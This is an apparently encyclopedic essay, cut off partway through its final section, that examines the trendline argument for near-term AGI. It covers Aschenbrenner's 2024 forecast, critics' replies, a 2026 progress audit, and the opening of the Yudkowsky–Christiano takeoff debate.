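# "Trust the trendlines" as an argument for imminent AGI

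## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work. People who expect it within a few years often get their date from the trendline argument. They chart some measure of AI that has risen at a steady rate for years, extend the line, and read off the year it reaches a level that amounts to AGI.

The argument usually comes with advice about how to reason. In *Situational Awareness*, an essay forecasting that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2027, Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) wrote of the people who had foreseen recent progress that "all they did was trust the trendlines". He wrote that the 2027 forecast "just requires believing in straight lines on a graph". Axios, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), put "Trust the trendlines" first among ten takeaways from the essay. The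 advice is for people who find the conclusion too strange to believe and people who want to know how AI will reach that point before they accept that it will.

The lines are straight because of the axis. Suppose a quantity starts at $y_0$ and doubles every $d$ years. After $t$ years it stands at $y_0 \cdot 2^{t/d}$. Taking logarithms gives $\log y = \log y_0 + (\log 2 / d)\,t$, which is the equation of a straight line whose slope depends only on the doubling time. A logarithmic scale, on which equal distances mean equal multiples, does this conversion for the reader. Here is a quantity that doubles every six months:

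| Years | Doublings | Size (start = 1) | Height on a logarithmic chart, in powers of ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 6 | 64 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 8 | 256 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 3.0 |

The size grows by 3 in the first year and by 768 in the fifth, while the height grows by 0.6 every year. Over five years, the size increases roughly a thousandfold, or by three orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

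The same arithmetic explains why advocates can be vague about what AGI requires and still fairly firm about when it will arrive. Suppose AGI needs a thousandfold improvement on this measure, which is about ten doublings, or five years at one doubling every six months. If the true requirement is ten times higher and the rate holds, the extra 3.3 doublings add only about 20 months. But if each doubling takes a year instead, the original five years become ten.

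### Five steps

Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. A measure of AI has risen steadily for years.
2. Nothing known will stop the rise before date T.
3. So at T the measure reaches level L.
4. Level L amounts to AGI.
5. Intuition, or the lack of a known mechanism, is no sufficient reason to reject this.

The chart is evidence for step 1 and for little else. (Even there, somebody chose what to put on the vertical axis.)

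Step 2 depends on the money, chips, data and ideas that drive the trendline. In August 2023 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, discussed possible obstacles in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*. Developers could run out of training data, or find that all the available computing power was not enough. The network design could be wrong. Or training a model to predict the next word could teach it too much about common words and too little about the rare ones that matter for, say, expert programming. Amodei thought all of these unlikely, but added, "We could hit a wall tomorrow." His assessment relied on knowledge of how the systems work, which a graph does not contain.

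Step 3 requires more than arithmetic. It assumes that nothing will stop the rise, while step 2 rules out only *known* obstacles. An advocate therefore needs grounds for believing that unknown obstacles are unlikely.

Step 4 is a claim about what the measure means. Amodei told Patel that a model's average error in predicting text (its "loss") falls so regularly that researchers can sometimes predict it to several significant figures, while "specific abilities are actually very hard to predict". He compared this to weather, where averages are easier to forecast than a particular day. Patel gave a good example of why it is hard to say in advance what level of ability would count as AGI. He said that if someone had told him in 2018 what the models of 2023 would be able to do, he would have called that AGI, but once he had seen those models, he thought they clearly fell short of human level.

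Step 5 is a rule about what counts as an objection, and it has a weak and a strong reading. The weak reading is that neither a feeling that the conclusion is absurd nor ignorance of how it would come about refutes it. That seems right. The strong reading is that anyone who can't name the obstacle that will stop the trend has to accept the forecast, which puts the burden of proof on the doubter.

A forecast doesn't have to treat either view as correct by default, though. Someone who gives the trend a 95% chance of continuing until T should give reasons for that number, and so should someone who gives it 30%.

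### Outside view and inside view

Forecasters often use past cases to quantify obstacles that nobody has thought of. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), Kahneman and Lovallo argued that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and so "neglect the statistics of the past". They attributed overly optimistic forecasts to the *inside view*, which starts from plans and scenarios for the case at hand. The *outside view* starts from how similar cases, called the reference class, turned out.

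The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, in *Beware the 'inside view'*, told the story behind the distinction. In the 1970s Kahneman assembled a team to write a school curriculum and textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year of work, the members privately estimated how long they still needed. The answers ran from one and a half to two and a half years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how comparable teams had fared from the same stage. About 40% had never finished. Of the rest, Fox could think of none that took less than seven years or more than ten. Fox had known all this while writing down an estimate in line with everyone else's. The book took eight years. (Kahneman calls the close match a fluke, and claims only that a well-chosen reference class gives the right ballpark.)

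Extending a line through one measure's own past is a form of the inside view, though it resembles the outside view because it sets aside the details and relies on the record. Kahneman's team forecast this way when it projected the pace of its first two chapters over the rest. "Extrapolating was a mistake", Kahneman writes, because the early chapters were easier than the later ones and the team's commitment was probably at its peak. The glossary of the forum LessWrong illustrates the inside view with a worker who gets a fifth of a project done per day and so expects to finish in five days.

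A proper outside view requires knowing how many other measures that had climbed steadily for, say, six years went on climbing at the same rate for another three. The answer depends on which measures are included. Even the trends for two crops in the same study differed. In the data that Scott Alexander discussed in *Is Science Slowing Down?* (2018), soybean yields kept growing at about 1% a year, while the growth rate for corn, around 3%, was apparently falling.

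A long trendline still has some value as evidence. Kahneman's team had only two chapters to go on, whereas a trend that has run through several generations of hardware and training methods has already held up through some surprises. A doubter who dismisses it because of one imagined difficulty is treating the case as unique, which Kahneman and Lovallo warned against, so both sides can cite them. Calling a forecast an "outside view" settles very little until somebody specifies the reference class, and LessWrong's glossary notes that people now use the term for much more than reference classes.

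### Why advocates distrust intuition

People are bad at judging exponential growth. The epidemiologist Adam Kucharski, in *Exponentially counterintuitive*, asks readers to imagine a drop of water in Wembley Stadium that doubles in size every minute. The water fills the stadium in 46 minutes. Ten minutes before that, the stadium is only a thousandth full, so a spectator might see no reason to leave.

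In a classic 1975 experiment, Wagenaar and Sagaria asked people to extend exponential series by intuition. Timmers and Wagenaar summarized the result with a simple model in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977). If a series multiplies by $e^{b}$ each year, people answer as if it multiplied by $\alpha e^{\beta b}$. An accurate forecaster would have $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both equal to 1. For most subjects, $\beta$ was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and about 0.04 when they saw a graph. The value of $\alpha$ varied a good deal from person to person.

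The error is large in the series Timmers and Wagenaar give as an illustration, which runs 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 for 1971 to 1975. The correct value for 1980 is 22,026, but with $\beta$ at 0.20 and $\alpha$ at 1, the model gives about 400.

The size of the underestimation depends a lot on how the series is presented. It shrank considerably when Timmers and Wagenaar showed 35 students falling series instead of rising ones, and the best quarter of the students answered correctly.

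Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls the 1975 study "seriously flawed" and complains that researchers increasingly cite it anyway. The evidence for the bias doesn't depend on that study, however. *Intuition and exponential growth* (2021) reports an experiment on the spread of disease. When subjects were told that cases were growing by 26% a day, 90% of them showed the bias, and their median answer was 15,000 when the correct answer was 999,253. A second group, told that cases doubled every three days, which is the same growth rate, gave a median answer of 256,000. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to extend trends in scatterplots, and found that they extended straight lines precisely and with little bias but consistently underestimated noisy exponential growth. That is a decent argument for logarithmic charts, on which exponential growth appears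 as a straight line.

In these experiments, the researchers fixed the rule of growth in advance. Timmers and Wagenaar's question began, "If nothing will stop this decreasing trend". So the subjects got step 3 wrong, the arithmetic of a rise that continues. The experiments didn't test step 2, judging whether a rise *will* continue. Someone who looks at a steep curve and guesses low may have multiplied wrongly, or may remember that epidemics run out of people to infect. The research supports the weak reading of step 5, that a number seeming absurdly large is poor evidence against it, but not the strong reading.

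### The attitude before 2024

Alexander's essay, in which AI was a side issue, gave the attitude its best-known slogan. Alexander had attended a conference about a paper by the economists Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb. They had found that transistor density kept growing by about 35% a year while the number of researchers working on it rose eighteenfold, and they found much the same pattern in other fields. Most attendees saw this as a problem to fix, but Alexander thought that steady progress from exponentially growing effort "ought to be our null hypothesis", which puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects something else.

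Somebody at the conference objected to step 2 on the specific ground that the supply of researchers can't grow exponentially forever, so science should soon stall. Alexander replied that the "Gods Of Straight Lines" were stronger than common sense, and imagined a futurist in 1970 scoffing at a million transistors on one chip, when "common sense was wrong and the trendline was right". Alexander granted that trends break. Moore's law (the regular doubling of transistors per chip) seemed to be slowing, and the Industrial Revolution had bent every long-run indicator upward. Alexander claimed only that the objection "that exponential trend can't possibly continue" has a bad track record. The essay supports this with examples but doesn't count how often the objection was right or wrong. This is a weakness, because a trend has to last a long time before anyone uses it as an example. The essay also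 suggests that AI could do science and so make up for the shortage of researchers, which means the reply doesn't rest entirely on the trendline.

The joke caught on, and people in forum discussions began to talk about "mysterious straight lines" in economic data, meaning trends that continued unchanged through world wars and major inventions. At least one participant worried that a few striking cases were getting more attention than they deserved.

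The pseudonymous writer Gwern applied this attitude to language models in *The Scaling Hypothesis* in 2020. OpenAI had just released GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), 117 times as many as its predecessor, GPT-2. Gwern had expected returns to fade at around 100 billion parameters, but found that "the scaling curves still are not bending!" Gwern argued from this that simple networks might be most of what AGI requires, if they are large enough and trained on enough varied data.

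Gwern cites the trend but also tentatively proposes a mechanism. In this account, a large network contains many small candidate solutions, and the ones that memorize do well early in training. As the data grows, memorizing every sum becomes more cumbersome than learning to add, so the network ends up adding. On step 4, Gwern acknowledges that the standard test scores would not have led anyone to expect what GPT-3 could do, and asks, without answering, how to predict which abilities emerge when. But Gwern does shift the burden of proof onto critics, telling them to ask whether there is any way the approach might work instead of looking for ways it might not.

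An early skeptical reply, *larger language models may disappoint you*, objected that the usual case for further scaling doesn't show when AGI would arrive, because it relies entirely on the premise that GPT-3 was smarter than GPT-2. An enthusiast who accepts that enough scale would produce AGI in principle still needs "some idea of when we might get close enough", and one large improvement doesn't provide that.

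Some of the impatience in later versions of the appeal to trendlines comes from how people received GPT-3. Gwern recalled in 2022 that people first scoffed at the waste of money, and that within half a year researchers were saying they had predicted it all along, since one gets the result "just" by extrapolating.

Right after the line about trusting trendlines, Aschenbrenner repeats the remark that models "just want to learn". His footnote points to the 2023 Patel interview, in which Amodei credits the remark to Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said it to him shortly before OpenAI started. Amodei had been building speech recognition at the Chinese company Baidu, and had noticed that performance kept improving with more layers, more data and longer training. Sutskever's remark suggested that the pattern was general, and between 2014 and 2017 Amodei saw it again in game playing and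 robotics. The slogan therefore began as an informal remark between two people who had run the experiments. The short version omits the conditions that came with it, which were that the models need good data and enough room, and that the numerics must be handled properly.

Amodei still reasoned this way in 2026, when he told Patel that "the exponential of the underlying technology has gone about as I expected", give or take a year or two. He was less sure he would have predicted the specific direction of code.

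## Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay and the case for AGI by 2027

The slogan comes from the first chapter of *Situational Awareness*, which Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, soon after OpenAI fired him. He calls it "strikingly plausible" that by the end of 2027 AI models will be able to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. He picks that job because an AI that can do it could then improve AI. He also uses it as his test for AGI, which he describes as a system that could fully automate his own job or his friends' jobs.

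The claim gets stronger as the chapter goes on. Near the end he writes, "We are on course for AGI by 2027", and adds that these systems will be able to automate basically every job that people can do remotely. Shortly afterwards he warns that "the error bars are large" and asks only that readers take the possibility "extremely seriously". These forecasts differ, since someone who gives AGI by 2027 a 20% chance could agree that it is strikingly plausible but could hardly agree that the world is on course for it.

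### Counting the orders of magnitude

The method is to look at two OpenAI language models, GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-4 (2023), estimate how much went into getting from one to the other, and ask whether the next four years will bring as much again. The unit is effective compute, meaning the computing power that goes into training, multiplied up for gains in algorithmic efficiency. An algorithm that reaches the same performance with a tenth of the computing power adds one order of magnitude (OOM), just as a computer ten times as big would. In OOMs, the count looks like this:

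| | Yearly trend | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to end of 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing power | 0.5 | 3.5 to 4 | 2 to 3 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 0.5 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3, best guess 2 |
| Effective compute (sum of the above) | 1 | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6, best guess 5 |
| "Unhobbling" | no figure | raw model to chatbot | chatbot to agent |

The figures for computing power are the firmest. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated that training GPT-2 took about 4 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations and that GPT-4 took between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵. Over the previous decade and a half, the largest training runs had grown by about half an OOM a year, mostly because developers spent more. Aschenbrenner thinks another two OOMs by the end of 2027 are very likely, since that would take a cluster of chips costing tens of billions of dollars. He calls three OOMs plausible, though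 that would cost $100 billion or more.

Algorithmic efficiency is harder to measure. The best data come from image recognition, where Erdil and Besiroglu found that the computing power needed for a given performance fell by about half an order of magnitude a year between 2012 and 2021. Epoch AI found a similar rate for language models, with wider error bars. Because the leading companies had stopped publishing their methods, Aschenbrenner has to work from prices and hints for the newest models. For example, GPT-4 cost customers about as much at release as GPT-3 had, and from this he estimates that better algorithms might account for half the gain between them. In a footnote, he calls this "a very naive calculation".

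Four years at one OOM a year makes four OOMs, or a factor of 10,000, but Aschenbrenner's best guess is five, or 100,000. The extra factor of ten has to come from the $100 billion cluster or from counting more than four years. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, nearly 4.8 years before the end of 2027, so his best guess is defensible on the longer count. With five more OOMs, a company could repeat GPT-4's training, which he supposes took three months, in about a minute. His full range is from a thousandfold to a millionfold, and at the low end the jump would be smaller than the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

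Aschenbrenner uses "unhobbling" for changes that get more out of a model's existing abilities. Asking a model to work through a mathematics problem step by step can help as much as a tenfold increase in effective compute. Training on human feedback led human raters to prefer a small model's answers to those of a model over 100 times larger. On a set of tasks from the evaluation organisation METR, GPT-4 scored 5% in its raw form, 20% as OpenAI released it, and nearly 40% after further training and with better tools. Each figure applies only to the kind of task measured. Aschenbrenner admits that these gains are hard to put on the same scale as the other gains he counts, and his main chart leaves them out.

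Yet much of the forecast depends on unhobbling, which he expects to turn chatbots into something more like a remote colleague who can work on a project for weeks. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. By his estimate, a model in 2024 could think coherently for a few hundred tokens, the equivalent of a few minutes of human thought. Millions of tokens would be the equivalent of months. In the board game Hex, a researcher named Jones had found that 1.2 orders of magnitude more computing power during play could replace about one order of magnitude in training. If language models behaved similarly, four orders of magnitude more thinking would be worth about three of training, roughly the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

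That passage is an inside view that relies on an analogy with a board game, and it contains no trendline. Its prediction turned out to be one of the better ones in the essay.

### From computing power to a researcher

The main chart shows estimated effective compute on its left-hand axis. Labels on the right compare GPT-2 to a "preschooler", GPT-3 to an "elementary schooler" and GPT-4 to a "smart high schooler", with "automated AI researcher/engineer" above them. Aschenbrenner chose these labels by judging what had impressed people about each model and at what age a child would have impressed them in the same way. He calls the comparison "highly imperfect", but uses it to calculate that AI is growing up three times as fast as a child and to predict that it will soon take the reader's job.

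So Aschenbrenner himself supplied step 4 of the trendline argument, the claim that the level the line will reach amounts to AGI, rather than deriving it from the chart.

Gary Marcus, a professor at New York University and a longstanding skeptic of language models, pointed this out within a day. In *AGI by 2027?*, Marcus (2024) wrote that the double axis "presupposes its own conclusion" and that every data point was imaginary. This criticism is fair for the right-hand axis but too harsh for the left, since Epoch AI's estimates refer to real training runs. Marcus also denied that GPT-4 was equivalent to a smart high schooler, arguing that it did some things better and some worse, did very few reliably, and produced nothing like the original projects that good students enter in science fairs. Aschenbrenner concedes some of this, describing GPT-4 as "still somewhat uneven", but attributes most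 of the gaps to hobbling.

Vox's *Where AI Predictions Go Wrong* asked why the automated researcher should be six OOMs above GPT-4 rather than five, seven or ten. At one OOM a year, an error of two OOMs moves the date by only two years, but an error of five moves it into the 2030s, and Aschenbrenner doesn't expect the pace to last that long.

He explains why in an addendum, which contains a better argument than the chart does. He used to think it was a mistake to single out this decade, since people always believe that they live at a special time. He changed his mind because the uncertainty should be over how many OOMs AGI takes and not over how many years. In symbols, let $f(x)$ be the probability density that someone assigns to AGI needing $x$ OOMs beyond GPT-4, and let $x(t)$ be the number of OOMs that developers have added by year $t$. Then

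$$P(\text{AGI by } t) = \int_0^{x(t)} f(x)\,dx,$$

and the probability per year is $f(x(t))\,x'(t)$. Years in which AI moves quickly through the OOMs deserve more of the probability. Moore's law in its heyday delivered 1 to 1.5 OOMs a decade, so at the essay's pace one year covers as much ground as seven to ten years did then.

This argument doesn't depend on comparing models to schoolchildren. It gives a reason to expect that AGI is more likely to arrive in a year of fast growth than in a year of slow growth, other things being equal, but it doesn't establish how likely AGI is by 2027. Someone who thinks the requirement is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10 OOMs should put the chance of AGI at 50% after five OOMs of growth, while someone whose range is 0 to 20 should put it at 25%. Data on past growth can't settle which range is right.

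The addendum also conflicts with the slogan, because Aschenbrenner expects the trend to slow after a few years. He argues that spending can't keep multiplying once a cluster costs a trillion dollars. Chip designers will have used up the gains from specialising chips for AI, and most of the suitable researchers will already be working in the field. He concludes that if the current scaleup doesn't produce AGI within five to ten years, "it might be a long way out".

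The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Vox, replied that AGI by 2027 is plausible "because we are too ignorant to rule it out". Nobody knows how far GPT-4 is from human-level research on the chart. That uncertainty is enough to call AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", but not to say that AI is "on course" to reach it by then.

A critic on an effective altruism forum objected to comparing AI models to a growing child. A preschooler is impressive for being able to learn almost anything, including how to become an AI researcher, and GPT-2 lacked that ability. The critic argued that the labels at the bottom of the chart therefore compare a few finished skills, while the label at the top implies a machine that learns like a scientist. The critic also thought that the idea of hobbling let Aschenbrenner dismiss any counterexample, because whenever someone names a thing that high schoolers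 can do and GPT-4 can't, he can reply that the raw intelligence is there but something is holding it back. Finally, the critic asked why, if AI research is as "straightforward" as Aschenbrenner says, ten thousand copies of GPT-4, the smart high schooler in his comparison, couldn't already do it.

The best answer is that the claim about hobbling can be tested. If a model has abilities that it isn't using, a modest amount of extra training should bring them out. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek tested something close to this when it further trained a language model by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. On problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition, the model's single-attempt score rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, with no additional pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text). So hobbling was more than an excuse, at least for mathematics.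 The point about learning is harder to answer, because a high score on fixed problems doesn't show that a model can pick up a new field as a student does.

A related complaint is that such claims can't be falsified. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, distinguish the weak claim that error rates fall as computing power grows, which experiments can refute, from the strong claim that new cognitive abilities emerge as error rates fall. They consider the strong claim unfalsifiable because it doesn't specify which abilities will emerge or when. Aschenbrenner is more specific, since he names a job and a year. But his rule that models get reliably better with each OOM doesn't specify what GPT-4 plus two OOMs can do that GPT-4 plus one can't, so his forecast is difficult to check before that year.

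### Past doubters as evidence

Much of the chapter's persuasive force comes from people who doubted deep learning (the training of large neural networks) and were wrong. Aschenbrenner concludes that "you should never bet against deep learning", and gives three examples in a footnote. Yann LeCun, Meta's head of AI research, said in 2022 that even a "GPT-5000" wouldn't be able to reason about physical interactions, but GPT-4 could a year later. Marcus listed problems that GPT-2 couldn't solve, which GPT-3 solved, and then problems that GPT-3 couldn't solve, which GPT-4 solved. The economist Bryan Caplan bet in January 2023 that no AI would get an A on his midterm exams by 2029, and GPT-4 got one two months later.

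These failures are real and embarrassing, but Aschenbrenner picked them because they are failures. He doesn't count how often skeptics were right, or how often enthusiasts announced something that didn't happen. A Vox reporter who had covered AI for six years gives a slightly more balanced impression. The reporter bookmarks confident statements about what language models can't do, and finds that "reasonably often" they turn out to do it already. The reporter calls the skeptics' record "decidedly mixed" but judges both camps "wildly overconfident".

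His better evidence is a benchmark called MATH, which consists of problems from high-school competitions. In August 2021, when the best models solved only a few percent of them, professional forecasters predicted the top score for June 2022. The actual score was about 50%, above even the upper end of their range, and the typical machine learning researcher had been more pessimistic than the forecasters. Here people wrote down numbers in advance, and nobody chose the forecasters for having been wrong. (Aschenbrenner did choose the benchmark.)

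Even so, progress on MATH doesn't show that scale alone was enough. The benchmark's creators had written that relying only on larger models would be impractical and that the field would probably need new algorithms. Google's Minerva reached 50% by attempting each problem 64 times and taking a majority vote, which is a form of what Aschenbrenner calls "unhobbling". If the creators expected progress to be slow, they were badly wrong, but they were less clearly wrong about what progress would require.

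These cases are also limited as evidence about 2027. Caplan lost a bet about an exam, and the forecasters misjudged a test score. These mistakes are good evidence that people underestimate how soon a model will do a specific task. Whether a model that passes all the tests can do a researcher's job is a separate question, and none of the doubters has been proved wrong about it.

In another footnote, Aschenbrenner writes that the "burden of proof" lies with anyone who thinks algorithmic progress will "suddenly come to a halt". A sudden halt would be surprising after a decade of steady gains, but a doubter need only expect a slowdown. If efficiency improved by a quarter of an OOM a year instead of half, four years would bring one OOM instead of two. His own forecast ranges from one to three OOMs, so it would be odd to demand proof from someone who expects one.

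### Data, reasoning and scaling laws

The obstacle Aschenbrenner takes most seriously is a shortage of training text. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on over 15 trillion tokens, while a large public copy of the web contained about 30 trillion after duplicates were removed. Repeating the same text helps, but after about 16 passes the model gains almost nothing. He accepts that without a new approach "we'd plateau", and that there is a "very real chance" of this. He counters that people inside AI companies seem confident, that deep learning has overcome earlier obstacles, and that models currently skim their training text when they could study it the way a student does, by working through a textbook, trying the exercises and discussing them with friends.

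Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, replied on the website Lawfare that these "are just faith that researchers will find a solution". This seems right about the insiders' confidence, which outsiders can't check, and about the appeal to earlier walls, which repeats the trendline argument. The textbook comparison is more than faith, because it describes what a solution might look like, but Kannegieter had a worry about that too. Aschenbrenner points to AlphaGo, a program that became superhuman at the game of Go by playing against itself. Every game of Go has a winner, but most real tasks have no such clear signal for a model to learn from.

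Later events support both Aschenbrenner and Kannegieter. Within months of the essay, three news organisations reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all run into problems with their next models (Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor, *Is AI progress slowing down?*). Training ever larger networks on ever more text had apparently hit trouble. Reinforcement learning then produced large gains, including DeepSeek's result, in fields such as mathematics where a computer can check the answer. Aschenbrenner was right that developers would find a way past the data wall. Kannegieter's distinction still matters, though, because only some of an AI researcher's work has a checkable answer. A computer can test whether code runs faster, but not whether an idea is worth three months of work.

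Kannegieter's flat claim that language models "can't reason" has held up poorly. It relied on results from 2024, such as GPT-4 getting under 10% right on arithmetic once the numbers reached five digits, and a top AI score of 43% on a set of abstract puzzles where people averaged 84%. Kannegieter's objection about hallucinations, meaning confident falsehoods, was stronger, and Kannegieter notes that the word appears only once in the essay's 165 pages. Errors add up over a long project. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and never notices its mistakes, will complete 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time. Aschenbrenner answers that a little reinforcement learning might teach models to catch and correct their own errors, but he presents this as a possibility, not a trend.

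Skeptics objected in 2024 that scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's size, data and computing power to its loss in predicting text, predict only that loss. Users care about what a model can do, the skeptics argued, and no known rule predicts which new abilities will come from scaling up by another order of magnitude. Aschenbrenner calls this a misconception. He writes that performance on practical tests also improves smoothly, and that seeing the trend is usually a matter of "finding the right log-log graph". For example, OpenAI found a consistent trend in performance on coding problems over six orders of magnitude of computing power when it averaged the logarithms of the models' success rates.

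That refutes the claim that *only* loss scales predictably. But finding a smooth curve afterwards isn't the same as forecasting it, and a later re-analysis of one collection of tests found predictable scaling in just 39% of cases. A smooth curve for coding problems also doesn't show which point on it corresponds to an AI researcher. The same skeptics saw "virtually no chance" that scaling alone would lead to AGI. They disagree with Aschenbrenner less than this suggests, because algorithmic efficiency and unhobbling make up at least half of his forecast.

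Marcus added that energy and computing power might run short. Aschenbrenner agreed that electricity was the main concern and devoted much of a later chapter to it, but the two differed over whether the shortage would slow progress before 2027. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, credits Aschenbrenner with seeing early that power would limit the industry more than chips would, and reports that the wait for large turbines reached six years.

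### How the forecast stands in December 2026

A year after the essay appeared, a reader on LessWrong audited it against public data up to June 2025. For computing power, the auditor started from an estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4 and drew the line that the essay implies,

$$C(t) = 2.1 \times 10^{25} \times 10^{0.5t},$$

where $t$ is the number of years since March 2023. The auditor then compared newer models with it. At this slope, a model that falls a quarter of an OOM below the line is six months late.

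| Model | Distance from the line, in OOMs | In time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | about +0.4 | about 10 months early |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | −0.24 | about 6 months late |
| GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | −0.2 to −0.5 | 5 to 12 months late |
| Llama 4 Behemoth (Meta), still in training | −0.76 | about 18 months late |

Several of these estimates are little better than educated guesses, but they suggest the largest training run was on schedule and most leading developers were somewhat behind.

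The audit's support for the rest of the count is weaker. For algorithms, the auditor multiplied together the published efficiency gains from better optimisers, network designs and data, for a total gain of 3.5 to 10 times. Spread over 15 months, that is 0.4 to 0.8 OOMs a year, a range that includes the predicted 0.5. But GPT-4 was 27 months old in June 2025, and over 27 months the same gains come to roughly 0.25 to 0.45 OOMs a year, which is below the prediction. A commenter also doubted the gains themselves, because few of the many promising new optimisers end up being used in large training runs. For unhobbling, the auditor estimated 0.56 OOMs a year, with a range of 0.2 to 0.9, but admitted that adding up such gains isn't rigorous. The target of 0.5 for unhobbling was also the auditor's interpretation, since Aschenbrenner says only that the gains are of "roughly similar magnitude" to the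 others.

The auditor concluded that the data roughly support half an order of magnitude (OOM) a year from each source. That is reasonable for computing power, but the evidence for the other two can't distinguish half an OOM from a quarter. Using a quarter for both would lower the four-year total by two OOMs.

The essay's industrial forecasts, from a later chapter, had a mixed first two years. Spending on data centres was on target in 2025, but the largest single clusters had 100,000 to 150,000 advanced chips, while the trendline implied about 300,000. Aschenbrenner expected AI revenue to reach a rate of $100 billion a year by mid-2026, and in March 2026 the best figure was $60 billion. If revenue doubled every six months, as he predicted, it would take a little over four months to reach $100 billion. About three months remained, so the forecast was a near miss at worst. Edison's *Situational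 Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026), partly written by AI, rated three of the essay's major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong (that openly available models would fade), two as open and two as too early to grade.

The essay's predictions about abilities held up well. When Aschenbrenner was writing, the best model scored about 60% on GPQA, a set of science questions on which experts with PhDs in the relevant field score about 80%. He expected models to master the test within a generation or two. Dubach reports that by May 2026 GPT-5 had scored 88.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 94.3%, and also counts the prediction about thinking time as a success. Chatbots also became agents, as the essay predicted. Many developers had less computing power than his trendline projected, so a good share of this success probably came from unhobbling, the part of the forecast for which he had no trendline.

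*On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026) quotes a New Yorker profile that lists four of Aschenbrenner's predictions for 2027: spending on AI would rival the American defence budget, Chinese spies would target AI companies, software firms would struggle, and AI would outperform people with PhDs at intellectual tasks. According to the profile, "All this has occurred". The list is impressive, but it doesn't include the claim that AI could do an AI researcher's job.

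That claim is still undecided, since its deadline is almost thirteen months away, but AI has certainly begun to speed up AI research. In November 2026 Aschenbrenner, who now runs a hedge fund, sent investors a 167-page letter with many figures on this. According to 晓静 (2026), in *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信*, the letter includes an estimate by METR, from Anthropic's internal data, that model ability on well-defined tasks was improving 1.9 times as fast as before, and that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Aschenbrenner himself estimates that algorithmic progress is two to three times as fast as it used to be.

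The second chapter of the 2024 essay predicts that once AI can do the researchers' work, millions of copies will fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year. Aschenbrenner calls this tenfold speed-up conservative. A speed-up of two or three times is large, but it still falls short of what he expects from automated researchers.

He has nonetheless become more confident. Dina (2026), in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*, reports the new date and a 65% loss for his fund in the third quarter. Faisal (2026), in *AI Is Now Building Itself*, notes that the fund was still up 88.5% for the year and that its owner is not a neutral observer. The Economist's *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s letter is wacky—and important* (2026) treats the letter as a sign of how far Silicon Valley and Wall Street have diverged. The fund's returns are weak evidence of when AI will be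 able to do research, since share prices depend on many other things. His argument has also changed. The letter forecasts about three years' worth of progress in 2027 alone, rather than a continued straight trendline, because AI is now helping to build AI.

People who know the trends well still disagree about where they lead. In late November, Patel hosted a discussion between the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects superintelligence in 2027, and the researcher Ege Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040 (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Erdil co-wrote the image-recognition study from which Aschenbrenner took his figure of half an OOM a year for algorithmic progress.

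## The Yudkowsky–Christiano dispute over which past trends count

An outside view of AI depends on which past cases go into the reference class, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano spent much of late 2021 arguing over that choice. Yudkowsky had been warning about dangerous AI since the 2000s, and Christiano was a safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI. They were debating *takeoff*, the transition from AI with limited effects to AI far beyond human abilities. Yudkowsky wrote an exasperated running commentary on Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, and the two then debated in an online chat (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021).

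Christiano predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling currently takes about 25 years, so growth would rise from under 3% a year to about 19%, and only later to 100%. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay near its usual rate until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds".

Yudkowsky expects dangerous AI but doubts the trendlines, though he still uses them for some purposes. In a comment on the chat, he wrote that both he and Christiano tend to forecast the near future by "extrapolating straight lines while those are available". They disagreed over whether the lines give any information about when AI becomes dangerous.

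### Christiano's case for smooth progress

Christiano argues that before anyone builds an incredibly capable AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one that is already very useful. If a company can raise some sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier somebody could have profited by spending half as much on an AI that merely transformed the economy. When many well-funded teams compete, they take the easy gains early, so no single step is very large. Christiano expects jumps mainly in neglected fields, where a large company can suddenly outspend a few hobbyists.

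Christiano also appealed to history. In a follow-up discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, he said he expected AI to develop like computers, aeroplanes, solar panels, genome sequencing "or basically anything else", and that Yudkowsky was forecasting it would be like nuclear weapons.

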